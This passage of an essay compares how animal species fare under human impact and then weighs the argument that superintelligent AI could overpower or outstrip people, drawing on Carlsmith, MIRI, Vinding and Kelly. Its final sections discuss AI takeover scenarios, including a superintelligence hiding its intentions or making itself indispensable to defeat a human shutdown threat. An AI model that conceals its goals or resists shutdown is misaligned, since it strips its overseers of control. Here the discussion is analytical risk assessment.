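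Street lamps can make the trap worse. On the Danube, Szaz, Horvath and colleagues (2015), in *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo*, found that bridge lamps drew females up from the river to asphalt that looked like water to them. In tests above the river, horizontally polarised light attracted five to ten times as many mayflies as unpolarised light of the same intensity. Dead mayflies and eggs eventually covered the bridge so thickly that the road no longer resembled water, but females kept landing there.

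These females die soon after laying their eggs, so they cannot learn from the mistake. People can correct it because they know which property of the surface causes it. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports a test in which a matt black surface with the texture of a rose petal attracted almost no mayflies, while smooth black plastic attracted many.

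### Plastic that smells of food

Why seabirds eat plastic is more disputed. Savoca, Wohlfeil and colleagues (2016), in *Marine plastic debris emits a keystone infochemical for olfactory foraging seabirds*, showed that plastic gives off dimethyl sulfide after time in the sea. Some seabirds use this smell to find feeding areas. Species that track it are nearly six times as likely to eat plastic as species that do not, according to the University of California, Davis release *Why do seabirds eat plastic?* (2016). The researchers concluded that the smell attracts the birds to the plastic.

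Plastic does emit the smell, but the evidence that the smell leads birds to eat plastic is weaker. Dell’Ariccia, Phillips and colleagues (2017), in *Comment on “Marine plastic debris emits a keystone infochemical”*, object that the original analysis counted three species as responding to the smell when experiments had found that they did not, and classified nine species that nobody had tested. They think sight is a more likely explanation, because petrels prefer plastic of certain colours whether or not they respond to the smell. Ocean currents also gather plastic and prey in the same places, so a bird could follow a reliable smell to a good feeding area and then pick up plastic instead of prey.

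One of the three disputed species is the short-tailed shearwater. *Alterations in characteristics of plastic ingestion and decreasing body condition* cites a 2010 survey on Phillip Island, Australia, in which every fledgling found on the beach had plastic in its gut. Birds that wash up on beaches may be less healthy than most, but if Dell'Ariccia and colleagues are right about this species, the trap can work without the smell. Either way, it is a trap because the birds respond to a cue that used to indicate food.

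Human materials can help nesting animals as well as harm them. *The role of cognition in nesting* (Lehtonen, Helanterä and colleagues, 2023) reports that leafcutting bees that build with plastic may keep parasites out, but when they nest in plastic straws, damp builds up and mould can kill the young. String strengthens the nests of great grey shrikes but sometimes strangles or injures the birds. Whether plastic is good for a nest therefore depends on details that a bird or bee is unlikely to discover before it builds.

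### How many animals a trap can take

A population can survive a trap if few enough animals choose it. Suppose that numbers multiply by 1.1 a year in natural habitat and by 0.6 in the trap, and that a share *p* of the animals chooses the trap each year. If the population is N this year, next year it will be:

N × [1.1(1 − p) + 0.6p] = N × (1.1 − 0.5p)

The population holds steady when 1.1 − 0.5p = 1, or p = 0.2, so it shrinks once more than 20% of the animals choose the trap. At 30%, it falls by 5% a year, and 1,000 animals become about 360 after 20 years. In general, if numbers multiply each year by g in good habitat and by t in the trap, the threshold is (g − 1)/(g − t).

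The population can decline even if the trap covers much less than 20% of the land. Suppose it covers 10%, but animals are three times as likely to choose a hectare of it as a hectare of natural habitat. The share choosing the trap is then 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9), or 25%, and the population declines. If the same land were obviously bad, like a car park, animals would avoid it and the population could keep growing until it filled the rest.

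A trap can also become more dangerous as a population shrinks. Suppose the trap has room for 150 animals, and they fill it before settling elsewhere. With 1,000 animals, only 15% are in the trap and the population grows by 2.5% a year. If a hard winter kills half of them, 150 of the remaining 500 are still in the trap, which is 30%, and the population declines. The population holds steady when 20% are in the trap, which here means 750 animals. Below that, each year's losses raise the share in the trap, so the decline speeds up.

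Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, modelled populations spread over a network of habitats and likewise found that traps do most damage when they are common, attractive and very harmful. Their model also suggests that species with high natural survival and reproduction are the most susceptible. This is surprising because in the simple calculation a higher g raises the threshold. Perhaps such species have more to lose when they leave good habitat.

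Animals can also lead each other into traps. *Density dependent habitat selection in response to habitat loss* reports that young reef fish settled on dead coral, which they would otherwise rarely choose, because adults were already there. Whether a population escapes a trap depends partly on where its preferences come from. *Trapped by habitat choice* argues that a trap is very stable if animals inherit their preference genetically. If they instead prefer the kind of place where they grew up, those that end up in good habitat by accident will raise young that choose it too.

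### Harm without a visible cause

Mayflies and shearwaters encounter the thing that harms them, but often an animal encounters only the result. A bird may return from its winter range to find its meadow already ploughed. Climate change is even harder to notice, because averages shift over decades, longer than most animals live, and the weather varies far more from week to week. Snowshoe hares turn white in autumn as the days get shorter, whether or not there is snow. Day length has not changed with the climate, so a hare gets no warning that it will be white on brown ground.

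Pollutants may have no taste or smell that an animal would recognise as a warning. From the early 1990s, the numbers of three vulture species in South Asia fell by more than 95%. Lindsay Oaks and colleagues reported the main cause in *Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan* (2004). Farmers were giving their livestock diclofenac, a common painkiller, and vultures that ate the carcass of a recently treated animal died of kidney failure. Carcasses had always been good food, and the contaminated ones looked no different. Even scientists took about a decade to identify the cause.

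Introduced disease can be just as hard to detect. People first settled Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, in the late nineteenth century to mine phosphate. The island's two native rat species disappeared soon afterwards. *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island* links their collapse to an introduced infection, which black rats from ships probably brought. A native rat could have caught it from another rat even if it avoided every miner on the island. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* describes the rats' disappearance as the only mammal extinction for which a study has adequately shown that disease was the primary cause, so such cases may be rare, or just difficult to prove.

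### Which harms an animal could trace to people

In its 2019 *Global Assessment Report on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services*, the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES ranked changes in land and sea use as the main direct cause of nature's decline, followed by direct exploitation (such as hunting, fishing and logging), climate change, pollution and invasive species. A more detailed comparison by Pedro Jaureguiberry and colleagues, *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (2022), kept the top two but put pollution third, ahead of climate change and invasive species.

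| Cause, in the 2022 order | What an animal may notice | Could it connect this with people? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in land and sea use | Noise and machines, then missing food or shelter | Sometimes, while the work is going on |
| Direct exploitation | Hunters, boats, dead or injured companions | Often, but less so with snares and nets |
| Pollution | Often nothing until it is ill | Rarely |
| Climate change | Unusual weather, food at the wrong time | Almost certainly not |
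| Invasive species | A new predator, competitor or disease | Very unlikely, unless it saw them arrive |

These rankings cover all biodiversity loss, including falling populations and damaged habitats, and the order varies from place to place. In the oceans, exploitation and climate change matter most. The ranking is also different for past extinctions, because so many of them were on islands. IPBES estimated in 2023 that invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and were the only cause of 16%.

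Few researchers have tested the connections in the right-hand column directly. But researchers still dispute whether crows connect a moving stick with a person they saw leave a hide moments earlier, so it would be astonishing if a hare connected a snowless November with power stations. Recognising people is valuable against hunters, and hunting is a large part of the second-ranked cause. It does much less against the other four. (Whether cleverer species nevertheless survive better is a separate question.)

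Reading people's minds would often help animals no more than recognising people does, because much of the harm is unintended. A vulture that could read a farmer's intentions perfectly would have learned that he wanted his cow to feel better. The farmer was not thinking about vultures and did not know the drug was poisonous to them, so reading his mind would not have warned the vulture.

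## Whether intelligence protects a species from human impact

Understanding more of human activity does not seem to protect a species from it. The great apes read people about as well as any animal does, yet nearly all of them are in decline. Rats and pigeons show no sign of reading people as well as apes do, but they live in most of the world's cities.

To test this properly, researchers would need to measure how well hundreds of species understand people, then see which are declining. Nobody has such measurements, so the large studies use substitutes. Some count how often a species finds new ways to feed, and others measure its brain size relative to its body size.

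### Inventive birds

Ornithologists often report unusual behavior in birds. At one wharf in New Zealand, for example, cormorants time their fishing to the ferries, whose propellers confuse the fish. The largest collection of such reports covers more than 3,800 cases of birds trying a new food or a new way of getting it, from 204 journals published between 1960 and 2018, according to *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*.

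McGill University's *Innovative birds are less vulnerable to extinction* compares these reports with the Red List, the standard classification of how close each species is to extinction. Across 8,641 species, birds with at least one recorded innovation were at lower risk than birds with none. Among the 1,248 species that had innovated, those with more innovations were at lower risk. Inventive species were also more likely to have stable or growing populations.

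A common bird that lives near people is more likely to be seen doing something new and less likely to be endangered, which alone could produce a correlation between the two. The researchers allowed for this by accounting for how many papers scientists had published on each species and whether it lived in cities. They also accounted for body size, generation length, diet, range of habitats and shared ancestry, since a dozen related parrots that inherited the same traits are not independent pieces of evidence. The correlation remained after these adjustments.

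But innovation was linked to lower risk only from habitat destruction, and made no detectable difference to the risk from hunting or invasive species. A bird that can switch foods has an advantage when people cut down its usual fruit tree, but switching foods doesn't protect it from being shot. Daniel Sol, one of the researchers, points out that the most innovative species have longer generations, which makes them more vulnerable to hunting.

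### Big-brained mammals

Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* reports that Eric Abelson compared several hundred living mammal species and found that those with larger brains for their size were more likely to be endangered. This pattern seems to be recent. Abelson later studied carnivores over the past 40 million years, and UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* reports that for most of them, a larger brain went with considerably lower odds of extinction.

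Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016), in *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, tried to find out why larger-brained mammals are at greater risk. They used path analysis, which compares different accounts of which trait affects which, to test 36 accounts on 474 species. In the best-fitting accounts, brain size was linked to risk only through slow breeding. Larger brains went with longer pregnancies and later weaning, and these in turn went with higher risk. If so, brain size should not help predict risk among mammals that breed equally slowly.

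The estimates treat the Red List categories as steps on a continuous scale of risk. A one-unit increase in the logarithm of pregnancy length raised risk by 0.49, and the same increase for weaning age raised it by 0.51. The remaining estimate for brain size was 0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.07 to 2.11, so brain size could have a substantial direct effect in either direction that the study didn't detect. Intelligence might even help mammals a good deal, if slow breeding harms them more.

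There are good reasons to think that large brains slow breeding. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, about a fifth of an adult person's total, and a mother has to supply it while her young are growing. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues also cite an experiment in which guppies bred for large brains had 19% fewer offspring than guppies bred for small ones.

Slow breeding limits how many deaths a population can replace. A population that can grow by at most 4% a year takes about 18 years to recover from losing half its members, even if people stop killing them. Rats in good conditions can recover from the same loss in a couple of months. A rat population can therefore survive even if its members are bad at avoiding people, but an ape population can't survive many fatal mistakes.

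The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the mammal study, 228 species faced hunting or other direct exploitation, and slow breeding predicted risk among them. Only 40 faced habitat loss without exploitation, and just 11 of those were threatened, too few to show whether intelligence helps. The study therefore provides little evidence about habitat loss, the one threat against which inventive birds did better. The disadvantages of a large brain may also differ between mammals and birds, because in many bird species other adults help feed the young.

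Brain size and innovation are not interchangeable either. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.046) across 144 bird species that people had introduced to new places. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* found that, among 203 birds of 15 species, those better at getting food out of awkward places did have larger brains and more innovations in the wild. Skill at learning associations and self-control were not linked to either.

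None of these measures has much to do with understanding people. The studies also leave out species already extinct, and they compare animals only with one another. No species in either sample could understand a plan to develop its habitat or object to it, so the results can't show how a species with that much understanding would fare.

### Clever animals in cities

Evidence that intelligence helps animals more in cities than in most places is mixed, even though cities are full of new foods and dangers. *Animal Cognition in an Urbanised World*, a 2021 review, found that nobody had yet shown a direct link between an animal's problem-solving and its survival or breeding in a city. Animals that did well on problem-solving tests were often just more persistent or active. *Novel Foraging Behaviors of an Urban Bird, the Light‐Vented Bulbul (Pycnonotus sinensis)* lists flexible behaviour among the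 traits that determine which birds live in cities, alongside body size, clutch size, diet and nest site.

Chow, Loukola and Solvi (2025), in *Impact of human presence and activity on urban Eurasian red squirrels*, tested squirrels at 15 green spaces in Oulu, Finland. At each site they put out a clear box from which squirrels could release hazelnuts by pushing or pulling levers. Of the 64 squirrels that tried, 53 learned to do it repeatedly. Fewer squirrels succeeded where more people were nearby. For each increase of one standard deviation in the number of people, the odds of success were nearly 60% lower, although with so few sites the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 81%.

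The squirrels at busy sites may have been just as intelligent, but many may have been too nervous to stay at the box, particularly as most of the dogs there were off the lead. The squirrels that succeeded were faster where there were more people, perhaps because they wanted to get back up a tree. Chow and colleagues didn't measure survival, so busy places might still favour clever squirrels in the long run. But their results suggest that people can stop an animal from using its intelligence.

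Cleverness around people can also get an animal killed. *The cognition of 'nuisance' species* (Barrett, Stanton and Benson-Amram, 2018) gives the example of the kea, a New Zealand parrot that opens cars and bins. People have killed kea for the damage they do. Long-tailed macaques steal visitors' belongings and return them in exchange for food, which requires some grasp of what people value. People sometimes shoot these macaques. Some African elephants have learned to move electric fences with their tusks, which lets them reach the crops but gives farmers a reason to kill those particular elephants.

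### Apes, rats and chickens

In 2016, IUCN's *Four out of six great apes one step away from extinction* put four of the six then-recognised great ape species in the highest risk category for animals still living in the wild. Re:wild's *The world's 25 most endangered primates 2023–2025* listed all great apes among the threatened groups of primates. Yet great apes that watched a man look for a stone anticipated where he would search. Gorillas are less well tested, but nobody suggests that they are endangered because they misread people.

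But apes have almost every other disadvantage. They breed slowly and need forest that people want for timber, farms and mines. Hunters can sell ape meat, and traders can sell the infants. It is illegal to kill or capture apes, but in 2016 IUCN assessed hunting as still the greatest threat to Grauer's gorilla, which lives in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo.

Rats and pigeons, by contrast, breed quickly, eat what people throw away and nest in buildings, so a new housing estate gives them somewhere to live. Rats learn to avoid poisoned bait, and pigeons can remember who chased them. These are only the lower grades of understanding, detecting people and telling them apart, but they have been enough for both animals to survive alongside people.

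Livestock need even less understanding of people to be numerous. More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any time because people breed them to eat. There are also well over a billion cattle, but the aurochs, the wild ox they descend from, died out in Poland in 1627. Cattle multiplied because people had a use for cows they could own, and the aurochs disappeared because people wanted its land for other things, not because it understood people less well than cattle do.

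Population figures can indicate whether people have spared a species, but not how well they have treated it. The chicken may be the most numerous bird there has ever been, but farmers commonly keep chickens raised for meat in crowded sheds and kill them at about six weeks old. A wild junglefowl might have a better life, even with the risk of being eaten by a leopard.

### The same gorillas, treated differently

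When species fare differently, the cause could always be some difference other than intelligence. Gorillas are a better test because people have treated groups of the same animal very differently.

*Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* (Robbins, Gray and colleagues, 2011) covers mountain gorillas living where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo meet, from 1967 to 2008. Rangers patrolled the whole area, and by the end they were removing more than 1,500 snares a year. Some groups of gorillas had become used to people, so guards could stay with them all day and vets could treat them.

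The guarded groups grew by 4.1% a year, while the others shrank by 0.7%. At those rates, 100 gorillas would become about 223 after 20 years with guards, and 87 without. Vets treated 42 gorillas for snare wounds, and all but one survived. Robbins and colleagues estimate that veterinary care explains up to 40% of the difference in growth and attribute most of the rest to protection from poachers.

Nobody assigned gorillas to these groups at random, so the guarded ones might have lived in better forest. *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif* mentions vegetation as a possible factor. But Robbins and colleagues found no evidence that food limited how well females bred. The guarded gorillas are also very unlikely to have been more intelligent than the others.

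The guarded gorillas had learned to stop fearing people. This is usually dangerous for a wild animal, and militias shot 15 of these gorillas. They did well overall only because most of the people they met were there to look after them, and a gorilla has little way of knowing whether that will still be true next year.

The most recent full counts put the world total of mountain gorillas at 1,063, with 604 in the Virungas and 459 in the Bwindi-Sarambwe forest (Virunga National Park, *A recent survey shows continued growth among the world’s last remaining population*). Guschanski warns in *We don’t know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild* that these figures may not be accurate, and a later estimate for the Virungas is between 639 and 669. A new count in Bwindi began in May 2025 (IGCP, *Landmark census of great apes in Bwindi, Uganda launched*, 2025). The final result is not yet out,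 but a Ugandan official said that preliminary data show an increase (Xinhua, *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts*, 2026).

Mountain gorillas were the only great apes whose numbers were rising in 2018 (Bittel, *Mountain gorillas are the only great apes increasing in number*). Grauer's gorilla belongs to the same species, but its numbers have fallen by about 60% in roughly 20 years (Senckenberg, *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas*, 2026). Fewer than 7,000 remain. The 2016 estimate was only 3,800, but the newer figure probably reflects better surveys, not a recovery. Grauer's gorilla numbers have held roughly steady in a few reserves that local communities manage. According to the assessment, the mountain gorillas' gains could quickly reverse if people stopped protecting them.

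### Whales and a river dolphin

Humpback whales failed to escape explosive harpoons, but their numbers rose once people stopped hunting them. Governments protected humpbacks from the 1960s, and a moratorium on all commercial whaling followed in 1986. The whales did not need to know about these protections to benefit from them. In the western South Atlantic, whaling had reduced humpbacks to about 450. In 2019, Alexandre Zerbini and colleagues estimated that this population had recovered to about 25,000, close to its size before whaling.

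Sperm whales have the largest brains of any animal, and they seem to have learned from each other how to escape whalers in rowing boats. But they have recovered from whaling much more slowly than humpbacks. A female sperm whale has a calf only every four to six years or so, compared with every two or three for a humpback. Ending the hunting is sometimes enough for a species to recover, but one that breeds slowly may need several human generations.

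Concern for a species does not always save it. The baiji, a dolphin that lived only in China's Yangtze river, was legally protected, and scientists had warned for years that it was disappearing. They planned to move some baiji to a protected lake beside the river, but moved only one, which died within months. In late 2006, Samuel Turvey and colleagues searched the dolphin's whole range in the main river for six weeks and found none. It is almost certainly extinct. Turvey's team concluded that the main cause was probably accidental deaths in fishing gear meant for other animals, in a river that a great many people depended on.

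The main difference between the baiji and the mountain gorilla was how much people would have had to give up to save them. Mountain gorillas live in a few small parks, and tourists pay to see them. Nearly 20,000 visited the Rwandan groups in 2008, bringing the park service about $8 million. To save the baiji, the authorities would probably have had to stop much of the fishing on one of the world's busiest rivers while enough dolphins were left to breed.

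### What matters more

A species' breeding rate probably matters most where people kill animals directly, because it determines how many deaths the population can replace. Where people change the land, the species' ability to live in the altered habitat matters more. Pigeons can nest on office blocks, but orangutans can't live where buildings have replaced the forest, however well they understand people. The bird study suggests that flexible behaviour helps a species cope with such changes, though it helps less when no food is left.

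Being useful to people can help or harm a species. It has made chickens numerous because farmers own them and replace the ones they kill. It nearly wiped out the humpbacks of the western South Atlantic because nobody owned the whales, and any crew that spared one left it for the next ship. Unusually for wild animals, mountain gorillas are worth more alive to the people living near them, because those people receive a share of the tourist money. But the gorillas' forest isn't expanding as their population grows. ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out* (2026) reports that villagers near Bwindi now plant trees outside the park so that they have less reason to cut those inside.

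Human concern for a species can make up for its low breeding rate, as it has for the mountain gorilla, but only if people keep paying for protection. Protecting the gorillas in the Virungas has taken more than 50 field staff per 100 square kilometres, over 20 times the global average. Intelligence may help a species attract this concern, since people find it easier to care about an animal that seems to think and feel as they do. If so, gorillas have probably benefited more from people's understanding of them than from their own understanding of people.

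## The argument from animals to superintelligence

Mountain gorillas are recovering because people decided to protect them. Writers on AI ask whether people could one day depend on machines' decisions in the same way. Studies that compare animals with one another can't answer this question, because the argument is based on humans, who have far more control over the world than any other species.

The argument is easier to test as a list of premises. The version about power goes roughly like this:

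1. People control what happens to other species mainly because people are better at certain kinds of thinking.
2. Agents that were much better than people at those kinds of thinking, and whose goals conflicted with what people want, would gain control over what happens to people.
3. People will build AI systems like that.

*Conclusion:* AI systems will control what happens to people.

The version about incomprehension needs different premises:

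1. Chimpanzees cannot understand most large human activities, because they lack the mental abilities and not just the information.
2. A superintelligence would be as far ahead of people in such abilities as people are ahead of chimpanzees.
3. No mind can understand most of what a mind so far ahead of it does.

*Conclusion:* people could not understand most of what a superintelligence did.

A machine could have power over people without being incomprehensible to them, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a program planned about as well as a competent civil servant, and a million copies of it worked together to take control of the world's banks and power stations. People could understand every step and still fail to stop them. Conversely, a machine that only printed theorems no mathematician could follow would be incomprehensible, but it would have no power over people unless they acted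 on what it printed.

The most careful writers have mainly defended the power version. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called it the "second species" argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), because people might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. He argues that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, that these AIs will pursue large goals of their own, that those goals will by default conflict with what people want, and that the AIs will therefore gain control of humanity's future. He was most confident about the AIs' intelligence and least confident that they would pursue large goals. Animals provide evidence mainly about the last step, since the gorillas' situation shows what can happen when a cleverer species wants the same forest. It isn't evidence that machines will have goals.

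The philosopher Carlsmith bases his argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) on six premises, none of which mentions animals. The AI systems in his argument must be able to plan, act on their plans and understand what they would gain from power over people. They must also outperform the best people, but only at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith uses chimpanzees only as background, and calls the argument from them "suggestive, but far from airtight".

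The starkest version of the argument is *The Problem* (2024) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. MIRI argues that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and control. It concludes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would use the planet in ways that people could not survive, with no more malice than builders feel towards the crabgrass on a construction site.

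The incomprehension version of the argument still depends largely on illustrations such as Urban's chimpanzee and skyscraper. Its premise about chimpanzees is fairly safe. Apes can often tell what one person is trying to do at a given moment, but no experiment has shown that any animal connects a building with the people who made it. Its premises about superintelligence are much more doubtful.

### Brains or culture

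Individual intelligence doesn't explain the timing of humanity's rise in power well. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, but that can't explain why people can fly to Tokyo now and couldn't 20,000 years ago. Our species is at least 200,000 years old, while farming is only about 12,000 years old and writing about 5,000. David Chapman's *Better without AI*, quoted by a commenter in the forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, argues that people were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that cultural evolution probably explains the change. Chapman exaggerates a little, since hunter-gatherers had fire and spears and had spread across most of the world before anyone farmed.

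Cumulative culture, the knowledge and technology that each generation inherits and improves, explains this much better. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the case in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), partly with stories of explorers who died in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills starved beside a creek in the Australian interior. They had been eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people also ate, but apparently hadn't prepared it properly. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Carlsmith also accepts that an uneducated person, alone, would do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

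Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 two-year-olds, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans, according to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007). In one test, the children copied the experimenter's way of getting food out of a tube, while the apes bit the tube or tried to break it. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that, overall, children and chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks about the physical world, but the children did much better than either ape on social ones. Herrmann's group concluded that people are specially equipped to learn from each other, rather than simply having more general intelligence.

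The physical half of this result is weaker than it looks. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did largely as well as apes on the tests. Tests that barely separate a baboon from a chimpanzee might also miss a real difference between a chimpanzee and a child. The original result also compared chimpanzees that were about ten years old on average with children who still had most of their development ahead of them. Testing human adults wouldn't solve this, because adults have spent decades learning from their culture.

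The premise about human power can be reworded to make room for culture. Katja Grace and Nathan Young's *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) attributes human dominance to "superior cognitive and coordination abilities". But if coordination is a source of power, corporations look like a problem for the argument. The same page raises them as an objection to a related argument about more competent agents: if it holds for AI, why don't corporations threaten humanity's future too? Carlsmith's remarks on corporations suggest an answer. Corporations consist of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them, at least in part. Neither would have to be true of an organisation made up of AIs.

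AI systems can also have culture. They start with a large part of ours, because developers train them on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. They can pass on what they learn far more easily than people can. One commenter in the forum discussion points out that it takes 20 or 30 years to turn a baby into an expert. An AI could perhaps copy itself, with all its skills, in minutes. So machines may be better placed to gain power if human power comes from sharing and accumulating knowledge than if it comes from the human brain.

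The philosopher Magnus Vinding doubts that this would give machines the kind of lead people have over chimpanzees. His *Chimps, Humans, and AI* argues that nobody can repeat the step people took from having no cumulative technology to having some. A machine could harvest more energy than people do, or store more information, but people already do both. He makes a similar claim about abstract thought.

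Vinding is right that the step can't be repeated, but a difference of degree may be enough to give one side power over the other. MIRI compares the situation to a 21st-century army fighting an 11th-century one. Both armies come from societies that accumulate technology, yet the older one would lose. Its soldiers could still have learned to use a rifle, and some could have learned how it worked. The importance of culture is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that people could not understand a superintelligence than to the claim that it could overpower them.

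How quickly machines could build up such a lead is uncertain. MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. In one week they would do about 192 years of thinking. But MIRI concedes that their technology would not advance 10,000 times as fast, because they would have to wait for experiments. The technology writer Kevin Kelly puts much more weight on this delay. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He is probably right about colliders, though smarter physicists might need fewer of them or find a cheaper experiment.

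### Chimpanzees and leopards

People and chimpanzees are only one pair of species. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, whose author admits to being no expert, finds that other pairs don't follow the pattern. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but leopards sometimes kill them, and chimpanzees do nothing to leopards that resembles what people do to both. Carlsmith makes the same point about mice, whose fate chimpanzees never controlled. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* adds that elephants have not come to dominate moths.

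If power grew steadily with intelligence, the cleverer animal in such pairs should usually have some control over the other. The evidence on extinction doesn't suggest steady growth either, since big-brained mammals are, if anything, more endangered than others. There seems instead to be a threshold below which extra intelligence gives a species little control over its neighbours, and above which it gives a great deal. Most commenters on the post thought the threshold was the accumulation of knowledge, but others suggested the bow and arrow, or shelter and stored food.

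The post's author thinks there could be a similar divide between people and AI, but sees no reason to be, say, 90% sure. Some commenters suggested abilities that might lie on the other side, such as copying oneself and never dying of old age. These are real advantages, but nobody can say from a single example how many thresholds there are or where the next one might be.

The power argument may hold even if there is no further threshold. Human societies have often conquered others because they had better ships and weapons, and often with the help of disease, without being more intelligent. Machines that could accumulate technology much faster than people might gain the same kind of lead without crossing another threshold. But the incomprehension argument depends on people being to machines as chimpanzees are to people, so it fails if the only threshold is one that people have already crossed.

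Another commenter questions whether the cleverer side tends to win. It does in chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss. But many conflicts are more like the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both die. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window in full view of a cleverer opponent will win, because the opponent's best remaining move is to swerve.

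A less intelligent party can win by committing itself to a threat, but only if the other side notices the commitment, believes it and can't prevent it. Gorillas can't make such threats. People could threaten to shut down every data centre unless the machines kept to certain limits, and they might mean it. MIRI would reply that a superintelligence would hide its intentions, or make itself indispensable, until the threat no longer worked.

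### One scale or many

Kelly rejects Urban's staircase of intelligence, which puts people on one step and machines on a higher one. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale, and says nobody has the evidence to do it. He adds that a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. He concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

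This goes too far. Carlsmith agrees that intelligence has many dimensions, but so does the quality of a house, and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a more careful objection. They describe general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. There are countless goals and environments, and any way of weighting them into a single score is arbitrary.

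The weights given to different abilities can change who counts as more intelligent. Suppose a person scores 5 for mathematics and 5 for dealing with people, and a machine scores 9 and 3. With equal weights, the machine has the higher average, 6 to 5. If dealing with people counts three times as much as mathematics, the person does, 5 to 4.5. But a machine that scored 9 and 8 would have the higher average whatever the weights were. A superintelligence is by definition close to this last case, so we can call it more intelligent than people without having a single scale.

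Without a scale, one can't say how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence would be. Yet the incomprehension argument assumes, among other things, that it would be *as far* ahead of people as people are ahead of chimpanzees. Even if both gaps are real, there is no agreed way to compare their sizes.

The power argument needs less, because a machine could be hopeless at many things and still be dangerous if it were good enough at the ones that bring power. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", brilliant at some things and bad at others that people find easy. Kelly also predicted that no single machine would do everything better than people, though this looks less safe now that one model can write software, prove theorems and hold a conversation. For the power argument, which abilities a machine has matters much more than whether they add up to a higher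 total. AI Impacts gives the example of a calculator, which is better than everyone at arithmetic but has no power over anyone.

Vinding questions a different part of the staircase, the idea that all people stand close together near the bottom. He describes a popular scale that puts rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the "village idiot" at 90 and Einstein at 100, with AI perhaps hundreds of points higher. Human ability in chess covers much more of the possible range. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a beginner has about 300 points and an expert 2000 or slightly more. Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would reach about 3600. If so, Carlsen at his peak was about 700 points below perfection and more than 2500 above a beginner.

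The Elo formula converts a gap in ratings into an expected score. A player rated D points below an opponent can expect this share of the points, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

For a gap of 700 points, 10^(700/400) is about 56, so the expected score E is about 1/57, or 1.7% (Vinding gives "around 1.5 percent"). In 100 games against the perfect machine, Carlsen could expect to draw three or four and lose the rest. A beginner could expect to score about one point in nearly three million games against Carlsen.

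The gap above the best human may therefore be small compared with the gaps between people, but it is enough for the best human to lose almost every game. This supports the power argument more than it weakens it, because a machine could beat people consistently without being unimaginably better than them. The example favours Vinding on the question of understanding. An expert is about as far below Carlsen as Carlsen would be below the perfect machine, and experts can follow a good deal of what Carlsen does, particularly with a commentary.

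Vinding's ceiling is probably too low, however. Public rating lists already put the best chess programs at or slightly above 3600, and their developers keep improving them. The programs earn these ratings mostly by playing each other, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable with Carlsen's. There may well be a ceiling, because most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If they're right, a good enough player can avoid losing to anyone, which isn't guaranteed in a contest over land or electricity.

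### Whether a superintelligence would care

Neither argument shows how a superintelligence would treat people. Some people treat chimpanzees very well. *Are We Their Chimps?*, a 2025 forum post, predicts that a superintelligence would be good to people. The post argues that it would have learned from human knowledge and would share memories with people, so it would see them as its precursors, identify with them, and extend its instinct for self-preservation to them. The post's example of a capable intelligence that behaved this way is Jane Goodall, who studied chimpanzees and spent decades speaking up for them.

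Commenters were not persuaded. One pointed out that chimpanzees have few rights. Another argued that Goodall's concern for them did not come from exceptional intelligence, since top mathematicians rarely become conservationists. Most people would rather chimpanzees did well, but they care more about other things and readily trade away the animals' welfare, numbers and freedom to get them. The post's author replied that people have limited attention and have to choose what to value, whereas a superintelligence could care about much more.

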